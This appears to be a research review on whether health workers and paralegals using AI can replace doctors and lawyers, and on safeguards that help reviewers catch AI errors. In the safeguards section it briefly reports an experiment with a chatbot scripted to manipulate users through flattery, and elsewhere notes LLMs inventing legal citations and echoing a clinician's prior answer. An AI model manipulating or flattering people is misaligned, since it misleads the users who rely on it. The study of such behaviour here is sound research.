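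Abaluck and colleagues could test how much this matters because academic doctors also reviewed the notes of 59 of the patients in the study. With AI, the share of plans in which these doctors found errors was 16 percentage points lower. The physicians who had treated the same patients saw a drop of only 3.6 points, which could have been due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risk better, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient who came in with a cough would not keep taking blood pressure tablets for years.

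This makes the favourable ratings from Penda less convincing, including the rating of 92% of the red alerts as safe and appropriate, because a recommendation can look sound in the notes and still be wrong for the patient. It doesn't invalidate the trial's main outcome, which was based on what happened to patients afterwards and was compatible with a modest benefit.

Neither study included doctors who used AI. If AI also improves doctors' decisions, an employer who compares health workers with AI to doctors without it would underestimate what patients lose when health workers replace doctors.

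A direct test of substitution would randomly assign patients to a clinical officer with AI or to a doctor, and compare treatment failures in the two groups. If about 2% of treatments fail, and patients of the same clinician have outcomes as similar as Penda's researchers assumed, roughly 9,200 patients would be enough to rule out one extra failure per 100, which is about the size of Penda's trial. Ruling out a small rise in deaths or hospital admissions would take many more patients because these events are rare. The Kenyan researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

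### Community health workers

Community health workers often have no formal clinical training, so they might gain the most from AI but also be the least able to correct its mistakes. Research on AI for these workers has mostly tested the AI's answers rather than the care that workers provide with it.

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. LLMs answered better than local clinicians on every measure, by an average of 0.83 points on the rating scale, and each answer cost less than a five-hundredth as much. The LLMs did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still outperformed the clinicians. This is one of the few comparisons in which AI has clearly outperformed more highly trained staff, but the study did not require health workers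 to use the answers. They had already turned patients' problems into written questions, and the study did not test whether they would have understood the answers or acted on them correctly.

*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, which is closer to practice, compared how health workers in Nigeria answered patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. It found that answers given with ChatGPT's help were more accurate, empathetic and trustworthy. Again, the study compared staff of the same kind.

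*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for a study that would record real consultations by Rwandan community health workers and test what an LLM could add to their decisions. Real conversations are a harder test than written questions because the patient may mention the important symptom late or not at all. But the study is observational, so a trial in which workers act on the LLM's advice would still be needed.

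### Scans by nurses and novices

Less trained staff may do better with AI when it helps them with a narrow technical task. An ultrasound scan of the heart normally requires a trained operator, because a slightly wrong angle can make the heart look smaller or distort measurements of how well it pumps. AI can analyze the image as it forms, guide the operator in moving the probe and score the quality of each frame. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* (Tupu, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) reports that such guidance lets even novices obtain images good enough for diagnosis. At least one guidance product has regulatory approval and is already on the market.

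The nurse operating the software doesn't need to judge whether a diagnosis is right. The software can immediately flag a poor picture so that the nurse can try again. The picture is also saved, so a cardiologist can look at it the next day. By contrast, if nobody asked the patient an important question during a consultation, a doctor who reviews the notes later won't find the answer there.

Even a good image can be misread. If the same novice also relies on AI to interpret the scan, there may be nobody present who can catch the AI's mistakes. Tupu and colleagues also caution that software which performs well on standard test images may do worse on a different manufacturer's machine, or on images with shadows and other flaws. A clinic should therefore test the software on its own equipment before replacing the expert operator.

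Nurses or midwives could similarly scan lungs or estimate how far a pregnancy has advanced, moving the probe while software judges or measures the images. Researchers can test this substitution directly by having a novice with AI and a trained sonographer scan the same patient on the same day, then comparing the results. For pregnancy, they can also check both results against an earlier, more reliable dating scan. The novice would have to match the sonographer on the final measurement as well as image quality, and on difficult patients as well as easy ones.

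### Which tasks suit less trained staff with AI?

Where there is no doctor to replace, adding AI seems reasonable even for general consultations. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. For many patients there, the alternative to a clinical officer with AI is a clinical officer without it. Penda's tool was cheap and its trial found no sign of harm (14 patients treated with AI were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 treated without it), so a small benefit would be enough to justify using it. Poorer public clinics might gain more than Penda did because their care has more room to improve, or they might gain less because they lack the tests and drugs that the AI recommends.

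When a doctor is available, the best tasks to give less trained staff are those in which the hard decision comes before or after their part. One example is a heart scan that a nurse captures and a cardiologist reads. Another is follow-up for a condition that a clinician has already diagnosed.

Care that follows a detailed protocol is also promising, because staff can check the AI's advice against a written rule even if they couldn't have worked out the answer themselves. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early evaluation, at two public facilities, of an LLM aligned with Kenya's rules for newborn care.

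An LLM may not be necessary for such tasks, though. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built simple decision trees for common conditions into its record software. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, staff followed the guidelines in over 90% of cases, compared with a national baseline of 40%. Penda was making other improvements at the same time, so not all of the difference can be credited to the software. But a fixed decision tree gives the same advice every time, and a health worker can learn its limits more easily than an LLM's.

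The first consultation with an undiagnosed patient is the hardest task to hand over to less trained staff. They have to notice what matters, describe it to the AI and then recognise which suggestions fit the patient. The Nigerian workers received many suggestions but could hardly tell which were useful. More accurate LLMs would help by making fewer bad suggestions, and models have improved since these studies. But officers at Penda fully followed only one in five pieces of good advice, so a better model might change their decisions less than one would expect from its test scores.

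## Can paralegals and other non-lawyers with AI do lawyers' work?

AI probably helps paralegals do many routine legal tasks faster and write them up better, but the trials so far don't show that paralegals with AI are as reliable as lawyers. Most of the trials compare law students who have AI with law students who don't. They have no comparison group of lawyers, just as Penda's trial in Kenya had no group treated by doctors.

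### Work that only lawyers may do

In most US states, only lawyers may give legal advice. A paralegal can research and draft for a lawyer who supervises the work and takes responsibility for it. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), a chatbot that gives users legal advice breaks these rules on "unauthorised practice" in most states.

England restricts non-lawyers less. Anyone there can give general legal advice, but the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves some activities, including the conduct of litigation, for authorised people and makes it a crime for others to do them. Firms had long let paralegals run lawsuits under a solicitor's supervision. *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* briefly put that practice in doubt.

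The case began when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys tried to recover unpaid fees from two former clients. It hired another firm, whose head of commercial litigation, Peter Middleton, was not a qualified solicitor. Latham and Barnstaple write that he handled the case almost entirely himself. In September 2025, the High Court held that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation, even under supervision. Miller and Nelson (2026), who represented the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives in the appeal, describe six months of significant uncertainty for firms.

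The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. It held that unauthorised staff may perform litigation tasks as long as an authorised person keeps responsibility for them, and that this person is then legally the one conducting the litigation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* adds that delegation requires "proper direction, management, supervision and control". The court left the details of supervision to regulators, according to LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026). An English firm can therefore give a paralegal with AI most of the work on a lawsuit, but the judgment doesn't settle how closely a solicitor must check that work.

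### Errors that nobody looks for

A patient who gets the wrong treatment may come back still ill, and Penda's researchers could count such returns. A legal error can stay hidden unless an opponent or a judge looks for it. In *Ayinde*, the council's solicitor looked for errors, but many people who face a legal claim have nobody to check it for them.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined debt cases in Los Angeles. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed there, and when they don't, the court can give the claimant a default judgment. The court's own lawyers therefore have to check each case against more than a dozen requirements, which they do in about four minutes.

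The researchers audited 188 cases in which companies that buy old debts had won default judgments. In 4% of them, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the company had sued too late. In 10%, it should have awarded less, and in 32% it should have made the company correct its paperwork first. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be quite different. But a paralegal who made one of these errors for such a company would still have won the case and probably never learned of the mistake.

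### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of an LLM in legal work, is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave 59 law students four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. Each student used GPT-4 for two of them, after about two hours of training videos. The researchers graded the work without knowing which of it had been done with AI.

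| Task | Average grade without GPT-4 (out of 4) | With GPT-4 | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to start a lawsuit | 3.14 | 3.31 | −24% |
| Contract with a house painter | 3.00 | 3.24 | −32% |
| Section of an employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | −21% |
| Memo advising a client | 2.92 | 2.85 | −12% |

Only the contract grades improved by a statistically significant amount. The weakest students gained the most on the complaint and the contract. Students whose grades on another task differed by one point differed on the complaint by an average of 0.66 points without GPT-4 and 0.16 points with it. Choi and his colleagues judged skill and improvement on different tasks, which avoids the error that made weaker radiologists seem to benefit more from AI than they did.

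The trial measured overall grades and time but did not score accuracy or invented content separately. GPT-4 also had little opportunity to invent cases, since three of the four tasks required no legal research.

In a later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had 127 law students do six tasks, two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. Vincent AI is a research tool that retrieves real legal sources, and o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Both tools improved the overall quality of the students' work on four of the six tasks, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Students also finished five of the tasks faster.

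The students' work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear gain only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they had been given.

The researchers found 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview and three in work done with Vincent AI. If all the students finished, each tool was used for 254 pieces of work, which makes about four hallucinations per 100 pieces with o1-preview and one per 100 with Vincent AI. If both tools were equally prone to hallucinate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. An earlier draft of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported that students with Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI. Both tools date from 2024, and newer models invent fewer sources.

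These results could make supervision harder. A lawyer who receives a muddled draft from a paralegal has a reason to check the law in it. If AI makes everyone's drafts clear and well organised but no more accurate, the lawyer loses that warning. The weakest paralegals' writing would probably improve the most, so their drafts would become the hardest to tell apart from good ones.

AI did improve accuracy in a narrower task. Worledge and colleagues built a tool that checks debt cases against seven legal requirements and highlights the passages it relied on in the case file. They tested it with 66 law students, who were 6.0% more accurate with the tool and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. On requirements that took a lot of document searching, the tool cut errors by up to 62%. They measured accuracy against labels from trained law students, with three independent readings of each case.

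Like protocol-based care, the task suits less trained staff because its requirements are fixed in advance, and the reviewer can check the answer in about 55 pages of documents. It is also easier to check whether a debt buyer's file contains a signed declaration than to judge whether a court would find it persuasive. A highlighted passage can still mislead, as CORA's sources sometimes did.

The way AI presents information may also matter. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This may be because readers have to check a summary against the original, whereas highlighting directs them to the original itself.

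In April 2026, Nick Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota released another trial, with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%. Students who used AI early in the work also did better later without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. This result is encouraging for anyone who uses AI to learn an unfamiliar area of law before drafting. But the trial covered only one exercise, so it doesn't settle whether years of AI use would harm junior lawyers' training.

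### Are law students like paralegals?

Law students are an imperfect substitute for paralegals. They have usually studied more law, which should help them notice when an AI has misread a case. But a paralegal who has handled debt claims for 20 years may know far more about how a particular court works. The trials could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well paralegals would do, depending on the task.

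Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar questions well enough to evaluate them. If they are right, paralegals working outside their usual area should struggle at least as much as junior lawyers.

A trial of whether paralegals with AI can replace lawyers would compare paralegals with AI, lawyers with AI and lawyers without it on the same case files. The files would contain known traps, such as an expired deadline or a defence that the client doesn't mention. Independent lawyers would then count how many traps each group missed and how many false statements of law it left in. Grading the writing would not be enough, because AI improves those grades most easily.

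### Legal aid staff

Legal aid organisations help people who can't afford a lawyer, so they could use cheaper legal work. Scheree Gilchrist of Legal Aid of North Carolina said, "We will never be able to 'lawyer ourselves' out" of the shortage of legal help (LawSites, *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers*, 2025).

In the main field study, *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and gave 91 people paid AI tools for one or two months. Afterwards, 90% reported being more productive, but Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports that only a quarter put the increase at medium or high.

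These are the participants' own estimates, not measurements of speed or accuracy. The Nigerian health workers also thought AI had helped them much more than the physicians' ratings suggested. Chien and Kim randomly chose some participants to receive extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues. But everyone in the field study had AI, so the random assignment can test only the effect of that support. Chien and Kim think tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public could expand services far more than giving AI to the lawyers.

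### Garfield AI and licensed paraprofessionals

In May 2025, the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales, the SRA, authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and guides them through the small claims process up to trial. The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law* lists prices from £2 for a polite reminder letter and says the AI does not propose case law, because of the risk of hallucination. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work.

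Garfield's users are not lawyers, but they can check some of the important facts. A freelancer knows whether a client has paid an invoice, even if she has never read the court rules. The design therefore leaves checking the facts to her and largely avoids the kind of legal research that went wrong in *Mata*. She may still not realize that some facts, such as an earlier promise to reduce the bill, are legally relevant.

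Garfield could also replace staff at other law firms. Its founder said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that other firms saw it as a way to handle more small debts without recruiting. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that Garfield claimed its first litigation victory in June 2026, a £7,000 judgment for a freelancer. One win is weak evidence of quality. An independent audit of a random sample of its claims, including uncontested ones, would be much better evidence.

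The SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, in February 2026 to handle immigration, including visa eligibility and routes to citizenship. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, writes that no other country's regulator currently takes this approach. Immigration is a harder test than small debts, because a wrong answer about eligibility could lead to someone losing the right to stay in the country.

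Some US states have instead licensed people who are not lawyers. Arizona's legal paraprofessionals can advise clients and represent them in court in limited areas, such as family law, without a lawyer supervising them. Washington created the first licence of this kind, but in 2020 its supreme court voted to phase the programme out, citing its cost and the low interest in it. Applicants for a licence limited to one area are tested on their knowledge of that area, which should help them catch an AI's errors in it. None of the trials described above included licensed paraprofessionals.

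### What supervision requires

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to AI. It is advisory, but its reasoning rests on model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* explains that managers must set clear policies on AI and supervise staff to make sure they comply. A separate rule requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that non-lawyers who work for them follow professional standards. Lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors before submitting anything to a court.

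The opinion calls for "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", according to Vaquill AI's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, so the amount of checking can vary by task. That is sensible, since a reminder letter needs less checking than an appeal, but the lawyer must decide how much is enough.

Later court rules have a similar weakness. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) analysed the New York court system's rules and guidelines on AI and argues that the legal system substitutes process for evidence. Courts tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently, but have no test results or shared measures of the tools' error rates to guide that review.

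Faster drafting also gives supervisors more to review. Suppose a solicitor spends ten hours a week reviewing 30 documents from paralegals, or 20 minutes each. If AI cuts drafting time by a quarter, the paralegals can produce 40 documents in the same hours. The solicitor must then spend over three more hours a week on review or cut each review to 15 minutes. A firm that counts all of the paralegals' saved time as profit has probably assumed the shorter reviews.

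### People with no lawyer

According to Worledge and colleagues, roughly three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer. For these people, the alternative to a paralegal with AI would often be a chatbot used alone or no help at all.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs that AI was already helping people sue without a lawyer. In about 2.8 million US federal civil cases, the share filed by people representing themselves rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it. He also checked freely written complaints in two types of case for AI drafting, and estimated that 13.9% of those filed since the release were drafted with AI.

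AI may not explain the whole increase. Self-represented people filed an average of 4,152 cases per quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. That is much more than 13.9%, although Cohen-Sasson's method would miss people who only asked a chatbot for advice.

The complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The people who filed them were no more likely to win. AI may have led people with weak claims to sue, or its users may have been less experienced, since they were more often filing for the first time. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but it suggests that a professional-looking complaint is not enough to win a case.

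A paralegal could improve an AI's advice by asking the right questions before any drafting begins, even without being able to correct its legal reasoning. In a pilot study in *LexPilot* (2026), 16 Chinese undergraduates read about a civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, compared with 68.1% for the other students. The study was tiny, but modest legal training seems to help people recognise which facts matter.

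A person working alone may also start from a false belief about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that an LLM may build its answer on that mistake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. A paralegal with a database and a supervisor could deal with many of these problems, even if a lawyer would catch more.

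As in clinics, the case for using less trained staff with AI is strongest where people would otherwise have no help, especially with forms, deadlines and well-defined claims. If these staff replaced lawyers, clients who already have a lawyer would lose some checking and may never learn which mistakes the lawyer would have caught.

Making claims cheaper to prepare helps a freelancer collect an unpaid bill, but it also helps companies that buy old debts in bulk. Worledge and colleagues warn that AI may lead debt buyers to file even more cases. If a paralegal with AI prepares twice as many claims and defendants still rarely respond, the court will have twice as many to check, and most of the people harmed by errors it misses will be defendants who never chose to use AI.

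## Which safeguards make professionals catch more AI errors?

If a court or clinic has more AI-assisted work but no more people to check it, each check has to catch more errors. The most promising safeguard so far is a warning on the answers most likely to be wrong. Making people pause or commit to their own answer first has a weaker record, and showing them the AI's sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. The experiments behind these findings tested doctors, medical students and members of the public, but not lawyers.

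### The cost of being more sceptical

A safeguard can easily do more harm than good if the AI is usually right. In the team-accuracy formula, it has to raise the catch rate *c* enough to offset any fall in *r*, the reviewer's accuracy when the AI is right. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. If a safeguard makes reviewers change one more of every 100 right answers to a wrong one, they get 9.5 more cases wrong. To make up for this, they have to correct 9.5 more of the AI's 50 errors, which means raising *c* by 19 percentage points. A smaller rise would be enough if missing an error did more harm than rejecting a right answer.

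A general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't help reviewers decide which answers to doubt. A better safeguard would make reviewers more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones.

### A traffic light on each recommendation

The team in Pakistan that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice later tested a safeguard of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026). They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six vignettes with or without the safeguard. All of the physicians could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each vignette, and three of the six recommendations contained a deliberate, clinically significant error.

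Physicians with the safeguard saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three LLMs' ratings of that recommendation. According to the registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75%, so the light would be red.

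Physicians with the safeguard scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could therefore be very small, or larger than the 11.6-point drop in physicians' scores that planted errors caused in the team's earlier trial.

As in the earlier trial, the score measures points earned, not the share of errors caught. Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks trials, lists 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and nine for a reasonable one. The 7.6-point gain covers both flawed and sound recommendations. If the safeguard helped only with the three flawed ones, it raised their scores by about 15 points. But some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting more sound advice when the light wasn't red.

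The trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference, because every physician in the safeguard group saw both. A trial with four groups, who saw neither, only the accuracy figure, only the traffic light, or both, could separate their effects.

The traffic light fails when the models behind it share an error. If all three rate a wrong recommendation 100%, the physician sees green. According to the registered plan, the three were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. This may not have mattered much in the trial, because the researchers had introduced the errors and GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to make them. In a clinic, the errors would be the model's own, and it would be more likely to rate them highly. The other two might do the same if, say, all three had learned from the same outdated guideline. Researchers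 could test this without recruiting physicians, by collecting recommendations that ChatGPT actually got wrong and counting how many turned the light red.

The light may also be less useful to reviewers with less training. Red means that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show the right one. A physician can work out an alternative, whereas a medical assistant might only be able to pass the case on.

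An experiment with members of the public gives some support to warnings that appear at the right moment. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example through flattery. People followed the chatbot's suggestions in 71.7% of decisions without a safeguard and 53.7% with a brief warning that they could dismiss. When they also had to reply to the warning in writing, the rate was 63.0%, not clearly different from either of the other two rates. Teaching people about manipulation beforehand lowered the rate to about 60%, but this drop could have been due to chance.

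The brief warning worked even though the software that triggered it disagreed with the script about a fifth of the time. But resisting a chatbot's choice of hotel is quite different from correcting a diagnosis, and the participants had not seen the warning hundreds of times. Penda's clinical officers often left red alerts unresolved until coaches and comparisons with colleagues put pressure on them.

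### Telling physicians who is responsible

Employers could also try to make reviewers more careful by telling them that the final decision is their responsibility. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 physicians and ten cases based on China's medical licensing exam. Physicians diagnosed each case, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

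The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. The first group received no statement about responsibility. The second read that they were fully responsible, and the third read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The fourth received reminders of their responsibility whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses |
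|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference, although the confidence interval runs from a loss of nearly nine points to a gain of nearly ten. The drop with equal responsibility could have been chance. A statement on a screen is very different from the threat of a lawsuit, so the trial provides little evidence on whether real liability makes doctors more careful.

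The gain from reminders was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that physicians caught more of the AI's errors. Physicians who received reminders agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those who received no statement, so they may have accepted more of its right answers. Physicians told that responsibility was shared equally agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses about as often as the reminder group, but their final accuracy was 22 points lower. This suggests that the reminders helped physicians choose between their own answer and the AI's. It is hard to be more definite with only 24 physicians in each group and no separate results for cases where the AI was wrong.

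Liu and Wu also report that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy far better with reminders, with an average gap of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the group without a statement. Liu and Wu probably averaged each physician's ten cases before calculating the gap, although their definition implies that they calculated it case by case. A case-by-case gap of 0.04 would mean that physicians were almost certain whenever they were right and had almost no confidence whenever they were wrong, which is hard to believe. If the cases were averaged first, the result shows that physicians had about the right level of confidence overall, but not that they knew which of their diagnoses to doubt.

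Reminders of this kind do not prompt a second look when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. In the study, physicians whose first diagnosis matched the AI's went straight to the next case.

### Pauses and first answers

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept advice. In an early test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or give their own answer before seeing them. The analysis covered 199 people.

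When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time without forcing and 48% with forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time without forcing and 27% with forcing. People without AI picked the right ingredient on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The published averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Across all the questions, this loss nearly cancelled the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong. If both effects stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. This threshold is rough because it is calculated from rounded figures. A 30-second wait per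 case would also add 20 minutes to the day of a reviewer with 40 cases.

A newer experiment with medical staff is more discouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and 0%.

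Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so accuracy on those is also the share of AI errors that participants caught. People who had answered before seeing the AI's answer caught 52%, while the others caught 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Their initial answers had not become less accurate, so they must have given up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. The dermatologists who used CORA did the same.

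In the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had failed. Even so, only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, though results might differ for a simpler failure. The researchers had told everyone the AI was 96% accurate in testing, and suggest that this may have led participants to question their own judgement rather than the AI's. The accuracy figure in the traffic-light trial could have the same effect in a clinic where the model does worse than on standard tests.

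Answering first can also make people doubt good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had already made a judgement were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted it. Even when they rightly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they made mistakes.

If the AI is an LLM, the reviewer's first answer can influence it too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI gave a second opinion, and in 3% when it gave the first. A clinician might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Answering first may still be worth the time because, as Schlicker and colleagues note, it could help preserve diagnostic skill.

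### Confidence scores, sources and explanations

An AI's confidence score is useful only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In Buçinca's experiment, displaying the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. The traffic-light trial averaged three models' ratings to reduce the risk of relying on one badly overconfident or underconfident model.

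*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that only 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Confidence signals and good explanations were among the factors that helped match them. But three of the 11 studies also linked reliance on AI to problems such as automation bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

The sources an LLM displays can help show whether its answer is right. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate CORA's sources on each of 192 questions. When at least two judged that a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's right one in 77% of decisions when they thought a source supported it, and in 34% when they did not.

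The same clue misled physicians when a source only seemed to support a wrong answer. Every participant saw sources and had to rate them, so the study can't show whether displaying them led to better decisions overall. Other evidence on the effect of sources is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources discouraged people from accepting wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which even randomly selected citations increased trust in an LLM's answers.

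*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This could explain why heatmaps barely helped Jabbour's clinicians, who still had to judge whether the highlighted part of the X-ray showed pneumonia. By contrast, a highlighted passage in a debt case directs the reviewer to a document that can settle the point.

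The wording of advice may also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to choose between calling for medical help and calling the police in mental health crises. An AI either recommended what to do or only flagged a feature of the case. When the AI was biased, participants were more likely to make unbiased decisions if they saw flags rather than recommendations. Flags take no extra time, but people might also be less likely to act on a good flag than on a good recommendation.

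### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the experimental evidence that they improve professionals' decisions. The order of the top three is debatable because Adam's experiment had by far the most clinicians but covered one unusual kind of decision, while the other two tested diagnosis with recent LLMs.

| Safeguard | Main evidence | Result | Main reason for doubt |
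|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about particular answers | 72 physicians (Qazi and colleagues), 150 members of the public (*AI Watchdog*) | Better diagnostic scores, less manipulation | The AI's own errors may be harder to flag than planted ones |
| Flags instead of recommendations | 438 clinicians, 516 non-experts (Adam and colleagues) | Less biased decisions | Only one kind of decision |
| Reminders at disagreement | 96 physicians in four groups (Liu and Wu) | More correct diagnoses | Physicians may only have accepted more right advice |
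| Pausing or answering first | 199 members of the public (*To Trust or to Think*), 48 physicians and students (Schlicker and colleagues) | The public caught more errors, but medical staff did not | Loss of right advice |
| Displaying sources | 46 physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | Effect on decisions unknown | No group without sources |
| Confidence score alone | 199 members of the public (*To Trust or to Think*) | No clear gain | Not tested on professionals in this experiment |

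A safeguard can increase trust without improving decisions. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, patients were no longer averse to diagnostic AI when the doctor assessed the case independently before looking at the AI's output. Participants saw this as protection against over-reliance, but in Schlicker's study, physicians and students did not catch more errors when they answered first. Randomly selected citations also made people trust an LLM more, even though such citations gave them no reason to.

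Decisions can also improve without any change in what people notice. The brief warning in *AI Watchdog* made people less likely to follow the chatbot but no more likely to report manipulation. A hospital could therefore easily choose the wrong safeguards if it chooses them by asking staff how much they trust the AI or how aware they are of its faults.

### Planting errors on purpose

A clinic can't tell from these experiments how many errors its own reviewers catch. It could find out by occasionally inserting known errors among the AI's real outputs and recording which ones the reviewers correct. Airport security has long used a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

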